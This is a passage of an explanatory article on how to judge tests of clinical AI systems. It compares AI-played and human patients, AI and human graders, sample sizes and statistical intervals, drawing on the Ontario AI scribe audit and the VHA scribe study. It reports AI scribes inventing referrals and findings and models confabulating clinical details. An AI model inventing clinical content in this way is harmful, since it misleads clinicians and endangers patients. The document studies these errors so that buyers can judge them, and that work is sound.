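| Patient | Grader | Improvement from training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
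| Psychiatrist | AI | 1.48 |
| AI | AI | 2.11 |

All three combinations of patient and grader favored the trained model, but with an AI patient and an AI grader the improvement was three times as large as psychiatrists judged it to be. The grader accounts for part of this difference, and the simulated patient also contributes. With the same AI grader scoring from 0 to 1, the improvement was 0.21 when psychiatrists played the patients and 0.34 when a language model did.

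The AI-played patients raised the trained model's score by 0.23 and the original model's by 0.10. Correcting the trained model's score by the original model's 0.10 would still leave it 0.13 too high. The trained model may have gained more because it was trained with this patient simulator. A hospital should therefore measure this increase separately for each system, and avoid testing a system with a simulator that the vendor used to train it.

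The trained model also took a median of 60 turns with the psychiatrists but 16 with the AI-played patients, while the original model took eight with both. The scenarios made patients hold back important facts. In one, a software developer has become manic because of a steroid he takes for asthma. He mentions when he started the steroid only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for asking. The psychiatrist or language model playing him has to judge whether the interviewer has done enough, and the language model may reveal the fact more easily. But the encounters with AI-played patients also used a different interface and had a limit of 60 turns, so the patients may not account for all of the difference in length.

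To see whether the same scenarios went well or badly in each setting, Schmidgall and colleagues calculated rank correlations across the 60 scenarios:

| Settings compared | Trained model | Original model | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist and AI graders, same transcripts | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychiatrist and AI patients, same AI grader | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Psychiatrists in both roles and AI in both roles | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

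The 0.09 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.35) means the fully simulated test gave almost no indication of where the psychiatrists would see the largest improvement.

Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers compared single simulated runs with the other runs of the same scenario, the correlation was 0.56 for the trained model, 0.72 for the original and 0.41 for the difference between them. Even a perfect simulator's results would probably not correlate better than this with a single encounter played by a psychiatrist. By this standard, the AI-played patients did well for the original model (0.68, against a likely maximum of about 0.72), less well for the trained one, and poorly for the difference.

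They were also better for testing some skills than others. The trained model's scores with the two kinds of patient had a correlation of 0.62 for how thoroughly it took a psychiatric history, but 0.09 for communication and rapport. The second figure was low partly because more than half of the simulated encounters scored at least 4 out of 5. AI-played patients may be reasonable for testing whether a system asks the right questions, but they are probably a poor test of whether people feel comfortable answering.

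Psychiatrists, who know which symptoms matter, played the human patients in this study. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists may have presented textbook versions of each illness, so the gap between AI-played and real patients could be larger than the study measured. They conclude that researchers can use simulated tests to rank models and look for weaknesses, but not to determine how large the differences are or which scenarios cause them.

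### Patients who forget, ramble or distrust

The error rate measured with simulated patients also depends on which kinds of patient are simulated. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 300 cases, with simulated patients who communicated either clearly or badly. Each of the bad communicators had two problems, such as a poor memory, anxiety or a tendency to ramble. With these patients, the best model's diagnostic accuracy fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, which roughly doubled its error rate, and the weakest model's fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The models' ranking did not change.

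These were older open models, and current systems may do better. The study also compared two kinds of simulated patient only with each other, so it can't show which kind is closer to real patients. But it shows that a tester can double or halve a system's error rate by changing how the simulated patients talk.

*A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* found a similar effect with a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. One patient might mention "my morning pill for my nerves", while another gives the drug's name and dose. In 500 simulated conversations, the tool's first guess at the medical concept was right 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy and 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. The failure rate could therefore range from 18% to 52%, depending on which patients the testers simulated. If the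 hospital knows how common each group is among its callers, it can weight the results as it does for urgency.

The simulator can also fail, and may fail more often with some patients than with others. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models explain discharge instructions to AI-played patients. They based 320 cases on hospital records and ran each case five times with each model, for 12,800 sessions. A second AI system supervised the patient and ended the session if the patient kept breaking character.

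Of the sessions, 6.9% failed. The supervisor stopped 6.3%, and 0.6% reached the 100-turn limit. The stopped sessions were failures of the simulation, not clinical errors. The failure rate was 16.9% for distrustful patients and 2.2% for neutral ones. Distrustful patients were also the hardest to teach. With GPT-5.5, their average comprehension score was 0.53, compared with 0.80 for neutral patients. Discarding failed sessions therefore removes a disproportionate number of difficult patients and makes the system look better than it is. Jang and colleagues avoided this by scoring the failed sessions too.

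Simulated patients can also fail more often with some systems than with others. Even in sessions that the supervisor approved as complete, the simulated patient revealed that it was an AI in 7.6% of conversations with GPT-5.5 and 1.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. A hospital comparing two products should report this rate for each.

Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients. On each of five criteria, including personality, health literacy and medical coherence, at least 91% of their ratings agreed that the patient fitted its description. This is evidence that the simulator follows its instructions, but it doesn't show that a system would do equally well with real patients, which Jang and colleagues have not yet tested. A simulated patient can sound convincingly distrustful and still answer questions that a real distrustful patient would refuse.

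### Actors and members of the public

Human actors also differ from one another. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI co-clinician, which talks to patients by video. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios. Each scenario had four encounters: one with AI co-clinician, one with a simpler version of it, one with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and one with a primary care physician. For ten scenarios, a second resident repeated all four encounters, for a total of 120.

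The researchers then checked whether the two residents' scores put the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.915 for the total score on the scenario's own scoring sheet, 0.545 for triage, 0.144 for how clearly the clinician explained things, and −0.063 for how well the clinician dealt with the patient's concerns.

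The residents graded the encounters they had acted in, so a low figure could come from different acting or different grading. A hospital can tell which by having other people grade the recordings. The high figure for the total score doesn't mean that two actors would produce the same error rate, since they could agree on the order while one gave much lower scores.

Actors can reveal problems that a text-based simulator would miss. In the pancreatitis scenario, a resident pointed to the area around the navel, and AI co-clinician took this to mean the upper abdomen. An AI-played patient communicating by text would have had to name the place.

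Actors still know the case they are playing, whereas people worried about a symptom often don't know what is relevant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to identify the underlying condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked. The researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgment than with the chatbots.

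According to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*, neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do with the models. Newer models may be easier to use, but a member of the public still has to decide what to type and then what to make of the answer. A scripted patient makes the first task easier, and a test that grades only the system's advice leaves out the second. If the hospital wants to claim that callers with heart attacks will call an ambulance, it has to test what people do after hearing the advice.

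The participants in this study weren't ill either. Someone with real chest pain might be more frightened or try harder to get a clear answer.

### What simulated patients are good for

AI-played patients are cheap, and they let testers change one trait while keeping everything else the same, as in the antidepressant study. Testers can't do this with real patients, because a person can't repeat a consultation with, for example, a better memory.

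Simulated patients are also the safest way to test a model in dangerous situations. Schmidgall and colleagues tested an original and a trained model on 256 simulated scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behavior, such as a patient who hides a suicidal crisis behind a minor physical complaint. Trying either model on real patients in such a crisis would have been indefensible. The original model failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 30.5% of the scenarios, and the trained model failed in 12.9%.

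Training with the simulator also improved the model's performance when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts, though by less than in the simulated test.

Simulated patients can reveal a fault even without an estimate of the gap. If the chest-pain system tells a simulated smoker with crushing pressure in his chest to wait until Monday, the vendor should fix this whether or not real callers talk like him. A doctor should read the transcript first, though, because the simulator may have caused the error. Mansouri and colleagues found that their simulated patients invented symptoms at a rate of 24.2% when their statements weren't checked. Checking each statement against the patient's medical record reduced this to 6.7%.

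### Measuring the gap with human actors

To estimate an error rate, the hospital should have actors play a random sample of the same cases. The actors should have the same interface and time limits as the AI-played patients, and the graders should not know who played each patient.

Suppose the hospital runs 500 cases once each with AI-played patients and finds errors in 50, or 10%. Actors then play 100 of these cases, chosen at random:

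| | Error with AI-played patient | No error with AI-played patient |
|---|---|---|
| Error with actor | 7 | 8 |
| No error with actor | 3 | 82 |

In these 100 cases, the system made 15 errors with actors and ten with AI-played patients, a gap of 5 percentage points. If b is the share of cases that went wrong only with the actor, c is the share that went wrong only with the AI-played patient, and m is the number of cases that both played, the variance of the gap is

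[b + c − (b − c)²]/m = (0.08 + 0.03 − 0.0025)/100 = 0.001075

The standard error is 3.3 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.4 to 11.4 points. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 11 points, so this result is no reason to ignore the gap.

Adding the gap to the 10% gives a corrected error rate of 15%. With q for the corrected rate and n for all 500 cases, its variance is roughly

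q(1 − q)/n + (1 − m/n) × variance of the gap = 0.1275/500 + 0.8 × 0.001075 = 0.0011

This gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from 8.5% to 21.5%. Without the correction, the hospital would have reported an interval of about 7% to 13%.

An estimate from the 100 encounters with actors alone would have had a standard error of 3.6 points. The 400 cases that only the AI played therefore added about as much information as 14 more cases with actors. At the earlier prices of $200 to write a case, $150 for a run with an actor and 50 cents for a simulated run, those 14 cases would cost $4,900, while the 400 simulated ones cost about $80,000.

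Simulated cases are worth more if they tend to go wrong in the same places as cases with actors. If only one case had gone wrong with the AI-played patient but not the actor, and six with the actor but not the AI-played patient, the 400 simulated cases would have been worth about 60 more cases with actors. Even then, they would save money only if the hospital could produce them cheaply, for example by having software write them from call records. The weak correlations between scenarios in the psychiatric study suggest that testers shouldn't count on close agreement.

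In generalizability theory, patient type is a facet with two levels, AI and actor. The 5-point gap is its overall effect, and the interaction between case and patient type is how much that gap varies from case to case. The hospital has to run some cases more than once with each type of patient to separate this interaction from chance variation. Patient type is a fixed facet because the hospital wants the error rate with people, not an average over people and simulators.

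The individual actors are a random facet, since other trained actors would do just as well. Suppose the system's error rate varies between actors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one actor plays all 100 cases, the standard error of the corrected rate rises from 3.3 to 4.5 points. If ten actors each play ten cases, it rises only to 3.5 points. Using several patient simulators built on different language models would also average out their differences, but it would not remove a fault they share, such as being too polite.

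The hospital can estimate the remaining gap between actors and real patients only during supervised use, but it can make an allowance for it beforehand. For example, clinicians who have listened to recorded calls might judge that the error rate with real callers could be from 2 percentage points lower to 5 points higher than with actors. The interval would then widen to 6.5% to 26.5%. Because the allowance is a judgment, the hospital should publish the interval both with and without it.

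The correction also doesn't work for errors so rare that the test finds none. Suppose the system catches all 300 emergencies with AI-played patients, and all 60 of those that actors also play. The upper bound on its miss rate is 1% for AI-played patients but 4.9% for actors. To claim a bound below 4.9% for actors, the hospital would have to make an assumption about the gap. If it assumed that the system misses emergencies at most twice as often with actors, the bound would be 2%. Poor communication roughly doubled the best model's error rate in the study by Mansouri and colleagues, but those were common diagnostic errors. The rate of a rare error, such as missing a heart attack in a caller who insists that it is heartburn, could increase far more.

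## Judging a test with few encounters

A hospital that buys a clinical AI system often has to rely solely on a test that someone else has already finished. It can't add cases, but it can still work out what a test of that size could detect.

| Different cases | Chance of seeing an error that occurs in 5% of encounters | Chance of seeing one that occurs in 30% | Upper bound on the error rate if no errors occurred |
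|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 51% | 78% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% | 45% |
| 12 | 46% | 99% | 22% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99.9% | 4.9% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the testers drew the cases at random from the target population, ran each one once, and noticed every error. Few tests meet all three conditions, so the table usually overstates how reliable a test is.

An error in a small test is more informative than the absence of one. If a system makes a particular error in one encounter out of a thousand, a test of two cases will show it only about once in 500 tests. A hospital that sees the error in such a test can be fairly sure that it isn't that rare, at least with cases like those. But if both cases go well, the hospital has learned almost nothing about how often the system makes errors.

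### Two recordings for 20 scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested AI scribes on two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the scribes' notes with the conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario found that all 20 approved scribes made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or a finding that the patient had no masses. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

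This is good evidence that these errors exist and were common on this material. Even without a bigger test, a doctor who uses one of these scribes has reason to check every drug name.

The results are much less informative about any single scribe. If a scribe made an error in one of its two notes, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. A scribe that errs in 30% of encounters has a 49% chance of making no errors in either recording. A scribe that errs in 5% of encounters will score better than that one only 47% of the time. They will tie 48% of the time, and the worse scribe will score better the remaining 5%.

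The mental health omissions show how little two recordings can say about a ranking. Since 17 scribes left something out at least once and six did so twice, 11 did well on one recording and badly on the other. That makes 23 notes with an omission out of 40, or 57.5%. Suppose all 20 scribes were equally good and each had a 57.5% chance of an omission in every note:

| Notes with an omission | Scribes expected if all are equally good | Scribes in the test |
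|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3 |
| One | 9.8 | 11 |
| Both | 6.6 | 6 |

The actual counts are almost exactly what chance would produce, but the scribes may still differ in quality. For example, one recording could have been much harder, so that 17 scribes failed on it and the weakest six also failed on the easier one. Because the counts fit either explanation, a buyer who chose the three scribes with no omissions might get the best products or only the lucky ones.

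The 40 notes describe only two conversations, so they are not 40 independent observations. If a doctor mumbles the name of a drug, many scribes will get it wrong. Some of the products may also use the same speech recognition or language model. With a correlation of 0.3 between scribes on the same recording, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 40 notes would give about as much information as six independent ones. With two other recordings, the share of scribes that recorded a wrong drug could easily have been 20% or 90% instead of 60%.

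The vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed each recording several times. A vendor could choose the best of three notes and still truthfully call it unedited. If errors in repeat runs were independent, a vendor whose scribe had a 30% error rate could submit two clean notes 95% of the time this way, instead of 49%. Nobody has shown that any vendor did this, but if one did, its scribe is less accurate than the results suggest.

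Accuracy hardly affected which scribes the agency approved. It counted for 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for the vendor's presence in Ontario, and a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still reach the 371 points it needed. The Auditor General recommended more weight for accuracy, a minimum score and live demonstrations. Supply Ontario rejected the added weight, agreed to set minimum scores and said it would consider live demonstrations.

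None of the Auditor General's recommendations mentions the number of recordings. Live demonstrations would stop vendors from choosing their best note, but a minimum accuracy score based on two recordings would still let many bad scribes pass. If the test used 24 recordings and allowed errors in at most three notes, a scribe that makes errors in 30% of encounters would pass only 4% of the time, and one that makes errors in 5% would pass 97% of the time. Every vendor could get the same 24 recordings, so most of the extra cost would be in grading 480 notes.

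Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors came up in testing, not in real use (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*). The errors did come up in testing, but that isn't reassuring, because the agency approved the scribes after those tests. Two recordings can't show whether the scribes perform better or worse in real appointments.

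*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports two stronger objections from physicians. One was that the tests date from 2024 and AI models have improved a lot since then. This is a good reason not to apply the old results to current versions, but it doesn't show how accurate those versions are. The other was that physicians have to review every note, so an error in a draft may not reach the patient's record. If 30% of drafts contained a serious error and physicians caught four out of five, 6% of the signed notes would still contain one.

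Physicians may catch fewer omissions than that. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two scribes with scripts based on real appointments. Of the 127 errors in the draft notes, 88 were omissions, which are hard to notice because the clinician has to remember what is missing. Ontario's scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, think the headlines about invented content missed the main problem. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the agency relied too much on vendors' reports about themselves, especially on security and privacy. More recordings would not have reduced that reliance.

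### Five cases for 11 scribes

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military, compared notes written by AI scribes with notes written by clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the study, in which Ashok Reddy and colleagues recorded five staged primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes write notes from the recordings. Three clinicians per visit also wrote notes from the recordings, according to Federal Practitioner. Six raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored each note on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points.

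The table gives the average scores. The scores for the two visits with accents come from a news report, *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026).

| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
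| Pharmacy visit | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The first three gaps were statistically significant. The other two were not.

The study is much more useful than a test of one product because it covers 11 scribes, so a single bad one can't explain the result. Using six raters per note also averages out much of the difference between strict and lenient raters. With 14 notes per visit, the study produced 420 ratings, or 4,200 separate marks, but they all concern the same five conversations.

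For a claim about primary care visits in general, the unit of analysis is the visit. The gaps in the five visits average 8.6 points with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the standard error is 8.5/√5 = 3.8 points. With only five visits, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, so it runs from −2.0 to 19.2 points. More scribes or raters would have narrowed this interval only slightly, because most of the variation seems to be between visits.

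A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The clinicians scored higher in all five visits. If clinicians and scribes were equally good, one of the two groups would score higher in all five by chance 2 times in 32, a p-value of 0.06. With only five visits, this test can't give a p-value below 0.05, however many notes and raters there are. The significant p-values for single visits mean that other scribes, clinicians and raters would probably show a gap with the same recording, but they don't show whether there would be a gap with other recordings.

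The average also depends heavily on the noisy visit, which contributes more than half of the total gap. Without that visit, the average would be 4.9 points. If 5% of a clinic's visits were that noisy and the rest were like the other four, the weighted average would be 5.8 points.

The gap was 23.5 points for background noise, much smaller for masks and smallest for accents. The size of the noise gap makes it plausible that noise is a serious problem for scribes. But only one visit had background noise, and it was also the only visit about back pain. The scribes might have done badly on it because the doctor described the examination in an unusual way, or because the recording was faulty.

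The results for masks are even harder to interpret. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* and the news report place the masks in the chest pain visit, and NEJM Clinician also says that noise and masks each featured in one visit. Melillo (2026), who reported on Reddy's conference talk, puts both in the same visit, and if that is right, nobody can separate their effects.

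The scribes scored higher with accented speakers than in the heart failure visit, which had no reported difficulty. Accents are unlikely to have raised the scores. The pharmacy and new-patient conversations may have been easier to summarize, and their raters may have been more generous, since six of the study's 30 raters scored each note. The lack of a significant gap in these two visits is therefore weak evidence that scribes cope with accents.

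To isolate the effect of noise, the researchers could have recorded each of the five conversations without noise and then added noise to a copy, which would have given them five direct comparisons. They could have done the same with accents by having other actors perform the same scripts.

A buyer would also want results for individual products, but contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from interpreting them, so an average of 20.3 could include several decent notes and some very poor ones. Quality scores also aren't error rates, since a well-organized note can contain a tenfold overdose. The study compared AI drafts with notes by clinicians who weren't under the pressures of a real clinic.

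This last difference may matter a lot. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared the clinician's note with an ambient scribe's note for each of 18 real outpatient appointments. The scribe's notes scored slightly higher, 37.1 out of 40 versus 34.6. They were slightly less accurate but more thorough and better organized, two of the areas where HealthDay (2026) reports the largest deficits for AI in the VHA study. Eighteen pairs are also too few to settle the matter, but they are a good reason not to generalize from five staged visits.

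In September 2026, Robles reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the Department of Veterans Affairs was seeking a contract to expand its use of AI scribes. Pilots with real visits can measure what the five recordings couldn't, such as how much clinicians correct the AI drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow, told Federal Practitioner that she knew of no research on the notes clinicians sign after editing an AI draft.

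### Sixty cases with both systems in each

A test can be too small to estimate an error rate and still be large enough to show which of two systems is better. This works best when both systems get the same cases, so that neither has an advantage from easier ones. This is simple to arrange with scribes. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, two scribes ran simultaneously during the same staged encounters. Systems that talk to patients need separate conversations, but testers can use the same scenario and actor.

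Cases that both systems handle correctly, or that both get wrong, don't help to show which is better. Only the discordant cases do, meaning those where one system errs and the other doesn't. Let b be the share of cases where only system A errs and c the share where only system B errs. As in the comparison of actors with AI-played patients, the difference b − c has a variance of [b + c − (b − c)²]/n over n cases, or (b + c)/n if the systems are equally good. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to equal 1.96 standard errors calculated with the second variance plus 0.84 calculated with the first. Solving for n gives

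n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]²/(b − c)²

Suppose system A errs in 20% of cases and system B in 10%.

| Design | Only A errs | Only B errs | Cases to write | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each system | – | – | 398 | 398 |
| Same cases, unrelated errors | 18% | 8% | 202 | 404 |
| Same cases, errors mostly on the same ones | 12% | 2% | 108 | 216 |

Testing the systems on the same cases always reduces the number of cases to write. It also reduces the number of encounters needed if the systems tend to fail on the same cases, which often happens when some cases are harder than others.

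Schmidgall and colleagues used this design for their psychiatric interviews. Psychiatrists played 60 scenarios with both models, and the trained model got the higher total score in 46 of them. If the models were equally good, each scenario would be like a coin toss, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. For a difference this large, about 25 scenarios would have given an 80% chance of a significant result.

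The comparison could have been even more efficient if one psychiatrist had graded both transcripts of each scenario. With different graders, the result of a close scenario could depend on which model got the stricter grader. This adds noise, though it doesn't favor either model if the researchers assign graders at random.

The same 60 scenarios were too few to compare the models on a rarer error, confabulation, where a model invents clinical details or records answers to questions it never asked. The graders found it in one encounter with the trained model and five with the original (p = 0.22).

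That p-value comes from only six scenarios, those in which exactly one model confabulated. The other 54, where neither did, don't affect the result. If the models were equally likely to confabulate, either could equally well have been the one that erred in each of the six scenarios, which makes 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The trained model never errs in one of these patterns and errs exactly once in six. Doubling these seven to include equally uneven splits the other way gives 14/64 = 0.22. With six such scenarios, the trained model would have needed a 6–0 split to reach significance (p = 0.03).

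A p-value of 0.22 doesn't show that the models are equally prone to confabulation. The measured difference is 6.7 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −1 to 14.5. To plan a larger test, we can put the observed shares into the formula, with b = 5/60 and c = 1/60:

n = [1.96√0.1 + 0.84√0.0956]²/0.0667² ≈ 175

If the true shares match the observed ones, the test would need about 175 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and slightly more if it were the exact test. But the observed shares are based on six events. If the true shares were 6% and 2%, the test would need about 390 scenarios.

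A model that clearly outperforms another can still be unsafe. The trained model recommended an inappropriate treatment in seven of the 60 encounters (11.7%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 22%), compared with 12 for the original model. That rate is too high and too uncertain for a system that works without supervision.

### Questions to ask about a finished test

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

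1. What exactly does the report claim? It should name the system version, the kind of error, and the encounters that the error rate is a share of. In Ontario, a chart of the results counts six scribes with incomplete information, while the text counts 17 that missed details in at least one note. Both figures are correct for their own definition.

2. How many different patient problems did the test include? Runs, products, graders and marks don't count. Biro found errors in 31 of 44 notes, or 70%, but the notes came from 11 scripts. The 95% interval is 56% to 82% if the notes are independent, and 41% to 89% if notes from the same script always go the same way.

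3. Who chose the cases, and had the developer seen them?

4. Does the report include every encounter? Testers may have left out failed runs, and vendors may have submitted their best ones.

5. Who decided what was an error? In the psychiatric study, an AI grader preferred the trained model in 55 of the 60 scenarios, compared with 46 for the psychiatrists. The two agreed about which transcript was better no more often than chance would predict.

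6. How high could the error rate be? If the report gives no interval, the reader can calculate one from the number of errors and the number of different cases. If there were no errors, the table at the start of this section gives the upper bound.

7. If the report compares systems, did they get the same cases, and how many cases were discordant? It also matters whether the testers chose the main outcome in advance. Schmidgall and colleagues fixed theirs before they knew which model was which, so they couldn't pick the most flattering of their many measures.

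8. How do the patients and the setting differ from real ones?

9. Who could catch an error before it harms a patient, and has anyone measured how often they do?

The answers determine how much a buyer can conclude from each result.

| Result | Strongest sentence it allows |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 scribes recorded a wrong drug from two recordings | "Most of the approved scribes got a drug wrong on this material, so doctors should check drug names." |
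| One scribe made no errors on the same two recordings | "This scribe can produce correct notes of these two conversations." |
| Clinicians scored higher than 11 scribes in five staged visits | "Clinicians wrote better notes than the average scribe from these five recordings, especially the noisy one." |
| The trained model won 46 of 60 scenarios | "Psychiatrists rate the trained model's interviews higher than the original's in most scenarios like these." |
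| Confabulation in one encounter compared with five | "The trained model may confabulate less often, but this could be chance." |
| No missed emergencies in 60 randomly drawn cases | "With 95% confidence, the system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies like these when patients are simulated in this way." |
| No missed emergencies in 300 randomly drawn cases | "With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 1% of them." |
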